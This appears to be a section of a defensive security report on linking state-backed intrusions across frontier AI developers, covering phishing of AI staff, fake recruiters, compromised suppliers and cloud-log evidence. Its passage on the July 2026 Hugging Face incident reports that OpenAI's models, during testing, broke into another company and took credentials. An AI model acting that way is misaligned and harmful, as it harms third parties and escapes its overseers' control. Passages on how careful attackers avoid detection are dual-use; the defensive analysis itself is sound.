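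Volexity found another link in the way the attackers set up their servers. According to HEAL Security, Volexity searched Censys, a database of machines connected to the internet, for an unusual combination of security certificates and remote-login software. Such a search can reveal servers prepared for other victims before those victims notice anything. Within days, in September 2025, every matching server had gone offline, which suggests that the attackers had learned of the investigation. A developer with old connection logs could still search them for the servers' addresses.

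The attackers had ways to learn of investigations. At one of Mandiant's clients, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation began, set to stay silent until a date months later. They also read the email of developers and system administrators at some victims. AI developers comparing evidence should therefore avoid discussing it on a network that an intruder may already control.

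### What tailoring left in common

| Trait | ProjectSauron | SolarWinds | BRICKSTORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry route | Unknown | Orion updates, with other routes in some cases | Often unknown, but mainly remote-access and other network devices |
| Code design | Modified Lua platform, common file format | "Tk" function names, patterned watermarks | Similar code in many samples, later rewritten |
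| Working habits | Collecting passwords on domain controllers | Activity from 08:00 to 17:00 UTC; switching off logging before intensive work | Activity from 01:00 to 10:00 UTC; copying servers through vCenter |
| Choice of targets | Users of an uncommon encryption program | A few hundred of up to 18,000 networks | Law, software and technology companies; email of key staff |

A shared entry route reveals the most victims, because everyone who uses the affected product can check for it. But an attacker with only a few targets can easily avoid sharing a route between them, for example by bribing an employee at one developer, exploiting a router flaw at another and stealing a contractor's password at a third.

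Code design is harder to change because new software takes time to write and test. In November 2026 the security company Check Point connected three China-linked campaigns through a shared framework called Sparrow. *Suspected Chinese Malware Supplier Tied to Three Hacking Campaigns* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the company suspected a common supplier. *Three China-Nexus Espionage Campaigns Linked Through Sparrow Malware Ecosystem* (The Hacker News, 2026) described targets in telecoms, government and other sectors on three continents. As with ShadowPad, such a match can reveal a second break-in without proving that the same people carried out both.

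Working hours are weak evidence that the same actor carried out two attacks. A nine-hour day covers 37.5 percent of the clock. If the same actor would work within those hours 90 percent of the time, and a different actor were equally likely to be active at any hour, the likelihood ratio would be 2.4. In the theory section's example, this raises the probability that the same actor was responsible from 2 to 5 percent. If the different actor also worked office hours in China, matching hours would hardly raise the probability.

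The choice of targets is also weaker evidence about the attacker when the victims are AI developers than it was with ProjectSauron. Any state that wants frontier weights has the same few companies to choose from, so attacks on two of them are poor evidence of a single attacker. What the intruders searched for inside each company could be more informative. For example, a link would be much more likely if intruders at two developers searched for the same obscure storage tool.

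### Whether five victims would be enough

A YARA rule works as well with two victims as with 30. If one AI developer found a tailored backdoor, an analyst could write a rule for it, and the other four could scan their appliances and backups within days. They could also search for the attacker's habits, such as copying domain controllers. With so few companies, they could use a broader rule even though it would produce more false alarms.

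But writing a good rule is harder with only one sample. Microsoft could identify the "Tk" names and the watermark pattern because it had many loaders and could see what stayed the same. An analyst with one loader would not know which details the attacker planned to change.

Someone also has to find that sample. ProjectSauron offers a very rough estimate of how long this might take against a careful state. If the attackers had been inside 30 organisations since June 2011, they had spent about 128 victim-years there before the first discovery, which implies a yearly chance of discovery of about 0.8 percent per victim. If they had entered the organisations steadily, the chance would be about 1.6 percent. With five victims, the first discovery would then take 13 to 25 years on average. The estimate depends on a single event, and detection tools have improved since 2015, but it is closer to the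 theory section's careful actor than to its average one.

Better detection rules help only after one victim has discovered an intrusion. In the theory section's example of five victims and tailored tools, the other four had a 1 percent yearly chance of exposing a silent victim. That example assumed that one victim's finding had a 5 percent chance of exposing another. If YARA rules and behavioural searches raised this to 30 percent, the yearly chance would rise to 6 percent. Even if every finding exposed every other victim, the yearly chance would reach only 19 percent.

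All three operations probably had far more than five victims. Kaspersky found more than 30 for ProjectSauron, and the SolarWinds attackers went further into a few hundred networks. Mandiant has not published a total for BRICKSTORM, but the known cases come from several industries. Each extra victim was another chance for an alert like the one in September 2015. Five AI developers would have fewer chances, though each could search its network far more often than most of these organisations did.

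### Whether AI makes tailoring cheaper

If AI can write a different backdoor for each victim, code design may become less useful for linking attacks. The 2026 evidence on this is indirect, and nobody appears to have compared in print how much work tailoring takes with and without AI. Mandiant reported that its red teams, which test clients by attacking them with permission, now use AI-driven techniques to prepare clients for emerging threats. But it still considered it critical to fix the human and systemic failures that let attackers in.

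The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI, which both relied on AI models, suggest that attacking a single company now takes less labour. Neither break-in shows how much the attackers would have changed their tools for a second target. The new versions of BRICKSTORM do not show whether AI has made such changes easier, because skilled programmers were rewriting malware long before AI could help them.

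The saving may hardly matter for a direct attack on a frontier developer, because states could already afford tailored attacks before AI wrote any code. Kaspersky estimated that ProjectSauron, which had more than 30 victims, needed several specialist teams and a budget that probably ran into millions of dollars. In the theory section's example, tailoring was worth up to about $9 million a year for each developer.

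AI also can't remove every trait the attacks share. An attacker who generates new code for each victim may still give the AI similar instructions, set up servers in the same way and copy the same kinds of machine once inside. Searching for attackers' behaviour, which Mandiant already recommends for BRICKSTORM, would then become more important.

Easier tailoring could do more harm to the evidence around the developers, because that evidence depends on states taking less care with contractors, suppliers and job seekers. Suppose AI let an attacker vary the 60 approaches in the theory section so well that each one's yearly chance of providing a usable link fell from 1 to 0.1 percent. The chance of at least one link in a year would then fall from 45 to 6 percent.

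## Recorded approaches to AI researchers, experts and job seekers

Public reports describe several state-linked attempts to reach people connected to AI developers, but far fewer than the 60 approaches a year in the theory section's example. In the best-documented case, from May 2024, hackers emailed OpenAI employees. Investigators linked those emails to attacks on governments and companies outside AI.

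### SweetSpecter

The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". An employee who opened the shortcut inside it would have seen a list of ChatGPT error messages. In the background, the shortcut would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets an intruder run commands on a computer, take screenshots and copy data.

The email security company Proofpoint named the activity cluster UNK_SweetSpecter. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* reports that the emails appeared to target fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint did not name the organisation, but OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes emails with the same attachment sent to OpenAI staff.

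Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, had already described SugarGh0st in November 2023 after finding it in attacks on users in South Korea and Uzbekistan. The shortcut sent to the AI staff was nearly identical to ones Talos had published, including their false timestamps. The command-and-control domain was new, but it had briefly shared an IP address with a domain from the earlier attacks.

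Neither match is conclusive, because another group could have copied the published shortcut and one IP address can serve many customers. But they are much stronger evidence together. Suppose the shortcut has a likelihood ratio of 10 and the shared address has one of 50. From the theory section's starting probability of 2 percent, the shortcut alone would raise the chance of a common actor to 17 percent, and the address alone would raise it to 51 percent. If the matches are independent, together they would raise it to 91 percent.

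None of the known earlier targets was an AI developer. Proofpoint had seen SugarGh0st used against an American telecoms company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. Cisco Talos inferred from the attackers' decoy documents, with low confidence, that the foreign ministries of Angola, India, Kazakhstan, Latvia and Turkmenistan were also potential targets. If OpenAI had compared the emails only with evidence from other AI developers, it would probably have found no match.

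The attackers kept using one domain for months after Talos had published it, and computers were still looking it up in mid-May 2024. They registered a new domain in March, and Talos saw computers looking it up until 21 April, more than two weeks before the emails that Proofpoint dated to 8 May. Those lookups may have come from other victims or from the attackers' own tests. If somebody had recognised the new domain in April and shared it, OpenAI could have blocked it before the emails arrived.

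OpenAI learned of the campaign from what it called a credible source, whose security team had seen emails going to employees' corporate and personal accounts. OpenAI contacted the employees and found that its filters had already blocked the emails to their corporate accounts. The tip helped OpenAI identify the group targeting its staff and find ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure, but it did not expose an intruder.

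OpenAI described the emails as failed attempts to compromise its employees' accounts, so no theft is known in this case. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, which could include model weights but also research plans or source code.

### TA419 and the policy experts

Two years later, hackers used the names of real AI experts to email other experts. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes the emails to a China-aligned group that the company calls TA419. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the hackers wrote as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, from 8 July, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The emails invited recipients to join a fake AI policy committee or help with a Senate report on export controls.

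In February, the group had also posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, according to Stan (2026) in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*.

Anyone who replied to the July emails received a link to a fake OneDrive login page. The page passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft as the victim typed them, then kept the session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a user logged in. Two-factor authentication with a code would not have stopped the attack. Proofpoint recommended passkeys, which do not work on a fake site.

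*Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes recipients who were experts at universities, think tanks and law firms, although its headline refers to AI firms. *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports fewer than ten recipients at a handful of organisations. Proofpoint thought this suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone".

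These people did not hold model weights, but access to their mailboxes could have helped a thief. A policy expert may correspond with staff at several AI developers, who would trust a message from the expert's real account. There is no public evidence that TA419 gained such access. InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the case, reports that analysts had not confirmed any successful break-in or leak.

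Proofpoint linked the emails to China through the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. It had seen the group try to steal passwords in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. Greig reports that the group imitated the websites of organisations including the Heritage Foundation (an American think tank) and the office of Japan's defence minister. As with SweetSpecter, the past activity that identified the group was mostly outside AI. Proofpoint published the first public report on TA419 about 18 months after the group's earliest known activity.

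The impersonation itself is weak evidence of a common actor, because many groups use the tactic. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* describes a different China-aligned group, TA415, which posed as the chair of a congressional committee on China in the summer of 2025. MITRE's *Social Engineering* lists many other groups that impersonate people, and the FBI (2025) warned that impostors had used the names of senior US officials since at least 2023. If the same actor would impersonate an expert 90 percent of the time and a different actor would do so 30 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise the probability of a common actor only from 2 to 6 percent.

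Some of the targets could share information, though. Alex Engler, a former White House official, received an email from the false Parker that seemed slightly off. He asked others in the field and realised the sender was an impostor. The real Parker told Reuters she knew of two people who had received such emails.

Using a real person's name created a risk for the attackers, because recipients at different organisations might all contact that person to check. If employees at several AI developers received messages from someone posing as Parker, the real Parker might notice the campaign before any of the developers did. An invented expert would have been less convincing, but there would have been no real person to warn the recipients.

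### The reuse in *Tall Tales*

Brown, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Tall Tales*, investigated a much larger set of approaches for the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The targets were activists and journalists, not AI staff, but the case is relevant because the attackers reused domains and personas across groups with different employers and interests.

The investigation began with Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist. In April 2025 he followed a link to what he thought was a documentary, but the page asked for his Google password and he closed it. He later received a fake Google security alert in traditional Chinese, which he does not read, and asked the Citizen Lab for help. Uyghur, Tibetan and Taiwanese organisations shared emails they had received, and Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist living in Britain, supplied at least 13 from a single month.

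The researchers used these messages to find more than a hundred domains used to target dozens of people over nine months. Many of the emails contained an invisible image that let the sender see when someone opened the email. Nearly all the domains hosting these images displayed the same Spanish cocktail recipe, copied from a real blog. A recipient could normally see only their own emails, but an investigator who had everyone's could see the shared servers and recipe.

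The Citizen Lab calls this group GLITTER CARP. Its infrastructure matched that of a cluster Proofpoint had seen attacking Taiwan's semiconductor industry in November 2024 and March 2025. Someone posing as an invented researcher called Amelia Chavez sent nearly the same text to a Uyghur organisation and a Tibetan activist. Emails from a very similar address had delivered the same backdoor to people in Taiwan's chip industry, but Proofpoint attributed those emails to another group. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether the two groups coordinated directly or worked for the same client.

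GLITTER CARP was suspected to be a contractor with several unrelated jobs. Documents leaked from I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, priced the collection of data from Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000. A company charging such prices has little reason to set up new servers for every customer. If a state hired such a contractor to approach AI researchers, an email sent from the same servers to a Tibetan activist might provide the evidence linking those approaches.

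The network also included more than a hundred domains that the researchers had not seen in attacks on civil society. The contractor may have used some of them for other contracts, and an AI developer could search its records for these domains. A match would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the contractor was targeting AI developers in particular.

The same person can also attract unconnected attackers. GLITTER CARP and a second group, SEQUIN CARP, both targeted Scilla Alecci, a journalist who had coordinated an investigation into China's harassment of its critics abroad. SEQUIN CARP tried to trick her into giving an app access to her mailbox. The groups used different methods and made different mistakes, so the Citizen Lab tracked them separately. A prominent AI researcher could receive approaches from several states in one month, and investigators should not assume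 that these approaches belong to a single campaign.

### How security researchers compared notes

In January 2021 Google reported that North Korean hackers had spent months approaching security researchers, whose field is about as close-knit as AI research. The hackers ran a technical blog and several Twitter accounts, and asked researchers to work with them on software flaws. Those who agreed received a programming project that installed malware when they built it. Visiting the blog was enough to infect some researchers' computers, even though their browsers and Windows were up to date.

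After Google published the names of the accounts and websites, researchers at different companies searched their old messages, and several announced that the same people had contacted them. Once they knew the names, they could recognize that messages that had looked like ordinary requests for help were evidence.

The responses also gave Google new information. The South Korean security company ENKI found that the hackers had sent its researchers a file that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Internet Explorer. Other targets reported that a link to an encryption key had drawn them to the hackers' blog. Two months later, the group set up a website for a fake security company, and Google noted that it had a similar link at the bottom of the page.

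This case is the clearest example of people in a small profession finding more evidence after one observer published. But Google had to make the first connection, and the targets examined suspicious files for a living. AI researchers may also be less willing to post about an approach, particularly if they had shown interest in a job or discussed confidential work. Staff might report more cases to a private contact trusted at every developer than in response to a public appeal.

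The campaign continued after it was made public. In September 2023 Google reported that North Korean hackers were again approaching security researchers, using at least one new zero-day. In one case they talked to a researcher for months on X before moving to an encrypted messaging app and sending a malicious file.

### Recruiters and fake consultancies

A job offer is a particularly good disguise because few people tell their employer they are thinking of leaving. In Operation Dream Job, which the Israeli security company ClearSky named in 2020, North Korean hackers posed as recruiters for Boeing, Lockheed Martin and other defence companies. They talked to employees of other firms and sent them job descriptions containing malware. In October 2025, the security company ESET described a new round aimed at three European defence companies, some of which worked on drones.

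In 2022, Google reported that a North Korean group posing as recruiters from Disney, Google and Oracle had written to more than 250 people at ten media, software and internet companies. Links in the messages led to pages that exploited a zero-day in the Chrome browser. A second North Korean group used the same set of exploits against more than 85 people in cryptocurrency and finance. Google suspected that the groups shared a supplier but had different missions. Each employer would have seen only a small part of this activity.

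More recently, the targets have included AI staff. In November 2025 the security company Validin described a fake hiring site aimed at American AI specialists and attributed it to North Korean hackers. Microsoft reports that several North Korean groups study job advertisements to learn an industry's skills, tools and language before they create a persona. The developers' job advertisements can help such a group sound convincing.

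Chinese intelligence officers may seek information by talking to people instead of hacking their computers. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about professional networking sites. AEI's *China’s LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) calls the bulletin unprecedented. According to South China Morning Post's *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026), the agencies were concerned about recruitment of people with access to classified information. Roepel's *LinkedIn Is The Latest Target For China's Spies, According To Federal Agencies* (2026) describes advertisements for fake jobs and interviews designed to extract non-public information.

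The warning was not specifically about AI, but the method would work well on an AI researcher who has just left a developer. An interviewer can ask about training methods or where a company stores its weights without sending a malicious file. The answers might help a thief, but the thief would still have to copy the weights.

A false consultancy can leave technical links to other companies. In March 2025 Reuters reported on a network of consulting and recruitment companies that had advertised to laid-off US government workers. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found that several of their websites shared an IP address with the site of a Chinese company. Reuters could not establish that the network worked for the Chinese government. A candidate who dealt with only one of these companies would have had no reason to connect it to the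 others.

### Applicants with false identities

Someone working for a state can also approach a company by applying for a job there. The nearest public example at a frontier developer is Anthropic's disclosure that people had sought jobs there under false identities, though it did not attribute them to a state. Other companies have seen large numbers of suspected state operatives apply. *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon's count had roughly doubled in a year, and that applicants were using AI to make false work histories harder to spot.

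*Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026) reports a more dramatic figure from the startup Endorsed. A fraud pattern does not prove where an applicant comes from, since other dishonest applicants may use the same tricks. The figure also concerns remote IT jobs, which are probably easier to get under a false name than a research post at an AI developer.

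Many of these workers depend on a laptop farm, a place in the United States where an accomplice keeps the computers their employers send them. The workers control the computers from abroad, so they appear to be working from an American home. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company Nisos infiltrated a group that used a laptop farm and also used AI in interviews.

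A single laptop farm can link hundreds of employers. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for running one from her home in Arizona. Her scheme had helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, and investigators seized more than 90 laptops. An employer that had noticed nothing could learn from one police search that it had hired someone using a stolen identity.

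Unlike the emails to OpenAI, these cases involved access to company systems. But North Korea mainly wanted the wages, and most of the employers had nothing comparable to model weights. To reach the weights at an AI developer, a fake employee would also need permissions that a new remote worker should not have.

Comparing job applications could work well even among a few developers. If an operator has 200 false identities and sends ten, chosen at random, to each of five companies, the chance that at least two companies receive the same identity is more than 99 percent. With 2,000 identities, the chance falls to about 40 percent. If the operator never reuses an identity, it is zero, and the companies would have to compare phone numbers, delivery addresses or passages in the work histories instead, as far as privacy law allows.

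### Who can see the pattern

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Email to work accounts and applications for its own jobs | Personal accounts and approaches to other companies' staff |
| Email provider | One sender writing to people at several employers | Conversations that move to another service |
| LinkedIn | One account contacting staff at several developers | Calls, meetings and files sent elsewhere |
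| Security vendor | Related emails or malware across its customers | People and companies that are not customers |
| Person approached | The whole conversation | Approaches to other people |
| Person impersonated | Questions from recipients who check | Recipients who do not check |

Personal accounts are outside an employer's view because staff have a right to private correspondence, which might mention a medical problem or a job application to a rival. OpenAI's filters could protect its corporate inboxes, but the company needed an outside source to learn that SweetSpecter had also written to employees' personal addresses.

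The services that can see the most approaches have commercial ties to the developers. Google runs Gmail and is itself a frontier developer, while Microsoft owns LinkedIn and is a major investor in OpenAI. Anthropic might be uneasy about asking either company for details of approaches to its staff. The services can avoid part of this problem by warning the account holder directly, as Google does when it suspects a government-backed attack, but the employer then learns of the attack only if the account holder reports it.

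The reporting rate makes a large difference when an actor contacts only a few people. Suppose a false recruiter writes to the personal accounts of nine researchers, three at each of three developers, and each has a 5 percent chance of recognising the approach and reporting it. The chance that anyone reports it is 37 percent, but the chance that at least two developers receive a report is only about 6 percent. If staff reported 30 percent of such approaches, the chance that at least two developers receive a report would rise to 73 percent.

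Researchers are more likely to report a recruiter if the report doesn't reveal that they wanted to leave. A developer could accept anonymous reports, or let an outside organisation collect them for the whole industry. The Citizen Lab played a similar role in the *Tall Tales* investigation, because activists trusted it with messages from their personal accounts.

### What a careful actor would change

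SweetSpecter could have removed much of the known link by writing a new shortcut file and renting a server with no history. TA419 could have avoided imitating real people, whom recipients might ask about the messages. Both groups could also have used a separate persona for each target and waited months between approaches to avoid sending an unusual number of messages at once.

A more patient officer would send no malware at all. Xu Yanjun's contact with the GE engineer began with an invitation to give a talk, which gives a security product little to detect. The officer could offer a researcher a well-paid consulting job, ask harmless questions for several months and raise the subject of the company's systems only in person. A vendor monitoring the researcher's email would see normal professional correspondence.

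Convincing personas take time to build, however. The Citizen Lab found an X account for Hans Witting, one of SEQUIN CARP's personas, because his name had appeared by mistake on an email signed by someone else. The account was less than two months old when the email arrived, and it had one post and no followers. A careful actor would need to give each persona a separate history, with colleagues and published work that a search would confirm. Microsoft has seen the North Korean group Jasper Sleet use generative AI to create personas faster, so the time required is becoming less of a protection.

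An actor's questions are harder to disguise than its names, accounts and servers, because they have to concern what it wants to know. If a fake consultant asked an Anthropic researcher about an obscure method of loading weights, and a fake recruiter asked someone at OpenAI the same thing, the match could suggest that one actor was behind both approaches, even if the names, accounts and servers were all different. An investigator would find the match only if both people remembered the question and told someone.

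## Recorded compromises of shared contractors, software and cloud services

A supplier's records already cover all its customers, so they are easier to compare than suspicious approaches to staff, which the staff must first remember and report. If an intruder at a data contractor opened the project folders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not those of other clients, the contractor's access log would be good evidence of an interest in AI, even if the intruder never touched the developers' own networks.

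### What the suppliers hold

| Kind of supplier | Example | What a breach could expose | Distance from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-labelling and expert contractors | Mercor | Training data, project details, workers' identities | Usually far, since the contractor has no need for the weights |
| Open-source packages | LiteLLM, TanStack | Passwords and keys on machines that install the package | Depends on the machine and what its keys open |
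| Analytics and business software | Mixpanel | Customers' names, email addresses and activity | Far |
| Model hosting | Hugging Face | Private models and datasets that customers store there | None, if a developer stores weights there |
| Rented computing | Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | Stored files and running systems | None, if the weights are on the rented machines |

A supplier breach is stronger evidence that the attacker was targeting AI developers when the supplier has few other customers. Suppose one supplier breach in a hundred belongs to a campaign against AI developers. If such a campaign would go through a particular web-programming package 30 percent of the time, and other attackers would choose it 15 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a breach of that package raises the probability of a campaign from 1 percent to only 2 percent. If a supplier works mainly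 for AI developers, other attackers might choose it once in a thousand cases. With the campaign's figure still at 30 percent, the ratio would be 300 and the probability would rise to 75 percent.

### Mercor and LiteLLM

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Nolan (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. The attackers reached Mercor through software that thousands of other companies also used, so they may not have been targeting AI developers.

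In March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. The build process for LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI models, automatically installed the altered Trivy. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) describes the two malicious versions of LiteLLM that resulted, which exposed cloud keys and other credentials on the machines that installed them. The versions were online for about 40 minutes. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

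Lapsus$, an extortion group, then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. AI Directory reports that the samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained data from TeamPCP's attack. Mercor would not say whether the intruders had taken customer data, and Nolan said reports that they had taken developers' datasets and project details were unconfirmed.

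Four terabytes could hold the weights of a large model, but the reported samples contained no weights. The breach more likely exposed information about people and projects. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that Meta halted its work with Mercor. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions over data that included contractors' biometrics and screenshots of their computers. The screenshots could reveal what a developer was training its next model to do, and someone posing as a recruiter could use the contractors' names.

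A state could also buy such data from the extortionists. It would then learn about several AI developers without leaving any trace at Mercor, and investigators would find only the criminals who had sold it.

Identifying the other victims took much longer than the attack. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) recounts that the security company CloudSEK published its estimate on 11 August, 140 days after the attack. CloudSEK used stolen data that the attackers had left in public to count more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software. It cautioned that its figures were a reconstruction of who had been exposed and needed independent verification.

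Each company could in principle have searched for the two version numbers on the day of the attack, but build machines are often temporary, and a company that deletes them after each job may also delete the record of what they installed. CloudSEK could fill that gap because the attackers were careless with what they stole, but a state would probably be more careful.

### TanStack and the cases with one known developer

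An attack in May 2026 is the clearest example of one supplier compromise reaching two AI developers, because both confirmed that it reached them. The attackers altered packages from TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications, and a worm (a self-spreading program) then infected other packages. The Hacker News reported that the campaign had been linked to TeamPCP.

Mistral (2026) found that the attack had affected one developer's device but not the company's wider infrastructure. The worm also led to malicious versions of Mistral's own packages, which stayed online for about three hours. This made Mistral a compromised supplier to its customers, which could include other AI developers.

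Malware from the TanStack supply chain attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that it stole some credentials from a limited set of internal source-code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property. No model weights were known to be within the attackers' reach, although a stolen credential can be a first step towards them.

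OpenAI and Mistral could learn that they had the same attacker without comparing secret evidence, because the compromised package was publicly known within hours. But the attacks on both companies are weak evidence that the attacker was interested in AI, since the campaign also hit UiPath, which makes automation software, and the search software OpenSearch.

Two other supplier breaches affected OpenAI, but public reports do not name a second AI developer as affected. On 31 March 2026 hackers published infected updates to Axios, a programming library unrelated to the news outlet of that name. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* puts the library's downloads at over 100 million a week, so other developers may well have used it. According to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), an OpenAI system that signs Mac applications downloaded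 one of the updates. The attackers could have stolen a certificate that would make a fake OpenAI application look genuine, but OpenAI had not seen this happen. Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group, which is the strongest evidence of a state actor in these package attacks.

The other breach was at Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to study developers' activity on its website. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that Mixpanel detected the break-in on 8 November 2025 and traced it to a deceptive text message. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives the date as 9 November. Mixpanel shared the stolen dataset with OpenAI on 25 November, more than two weeks later. The breach gave the attacker no access to model weights, but the dataset held names, email addresses and rough locations, which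 OpenAI warned could be used to write convincing phishing emails.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is useful because both Hugging Face and OpenAI published accounts of what they knew and when. OpenAI's models carried out the break-in while the company was testing them, and most of their activity against Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

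Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents but did not identify the model they ran on, and it gave no server names or accounts that other companies could search for.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe, and nobody made the connection. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an account on a third company's storage service and contacted Hugging Face again.

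This time the evidence matched in three ways. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had taken them. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI first suspected from the credentials that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and the other two matches strengthened that suspicion. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July.

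The match therefore came four days after Hugging Face's announcement and about nine days after the 11 July activity. If Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server by 17 July, asking about it then could have saved three days. A company that contacts a breached supplier should ask whether it has lost data and whether its own systems appear in the evidence.

Accounts differ on what alerted OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites sources who told Reuters that the company did not know until it saw Hugging Face's post. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. Both accounts place the discovery after the post, so it is hard to tell how much the post helped.

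Two victims of a state attacker would find this harder, because neither would have the attacker's saved files and the server in the evidence would be one the state had rented.

Credentials are good evidence to compare because a long random key is very unlikely to turn up in two investigations by chance, although two thieves could have copied the same leaked key. Companies could exchange hashes of stolen keys to look for matches without revealing the keys.

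### Storm-0558

A cloud provider can find other victims of an attack without asking them, as Microsoft did in 2023. That May, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the digital tokens that let users into their mailboxes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks also let the group open mailboxes at almost any organisation.

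The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an inquiry by a panel of US officials and outside experts. The department paid for a premium licence that included the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes. Its security staff had listed the applications that normally opened the department's mailboxes and written a rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag anything unusual. The rule had raised false alarms before, but when it raised several alerts on 16 June, analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

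Microsoft then found the other victims through its records. It recognised servers associated with Storm-0558 and first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices. It notified a British organisation on 19 June and the US Commerce Department on 23 June. On 26 June it realised that someone had used its key to forge the tokens.

Microsoft's systems no longer used that key to sign anything, so every new token with its signature came from the attackers. Microsoft could therefore search for these tokens across all its customers with almost no risk of a false match. It eventually identified 22 affected organisations, including the State Department, and 503 related personal accounts.

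MailItemsAccessed, the customers' log, let the State Department notice that something was reading its email. Microsoft's own records of tokens and logins then showed which other customers the same intruder had reached. Without the customers' log, Microsoft might not have known to look, and the board criticised the company for failing to detect the stolen key on its own.

Most of the other victims could not have raised the alarm because, the board found, few, if any, had bought the premium log. When Microsoft turned it on for them, it recorded only new activity, so British investigators could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity. Microsoft at first told the Commerce Department that the attackers had accessed the department's data on 21 June, but later records showed that the first access was on 6 June.

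The board also heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail, so buying it would not have been enough. If the State Department was the only one of the 22 organisations that would have noticed, and the group had chosen five of the 22 at random, there was a 77 percent chance that the State Department would not have been among them. Microsoft believed that the group had limited its targets to reduce the risk of detection, and a state interested only in frontier weights could limit them further.

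The State Department was also somewhat lucky. Microsoft told the board that Storm-0558 had used better-hidden networks in the past, and that an earlier disruption had probably forced it onto servers that were easier to identify. Even so, Microsoft never established how the group obtained the key, because it lacked logs showing when or how the key left.

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to MailItemsAccessed is a log of every read of the stored weight files. Amazon and Google cloud customers generally have to turn on this kind of logging themselves. A frontier developer can easily afford it, but should also check that it works. In November 2025, OpenAI made a configuration error that stopped some events from reaching the audit logs it offers to business customers. A second fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught the error, and OpenAI learned of the gap from a customer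 in February 2026.

### What a cloud provider can see across tenants

A cloud provider's customers are called tenants because they share its machines. The provider can usually see which accounts log in to manage a tenant's systems, and from which addresses. It can also see commands that create new keys or copy storage, and the size and destination of network transfers. It generally cannot read files that the tenant encrypts with keys only the tenant controls.

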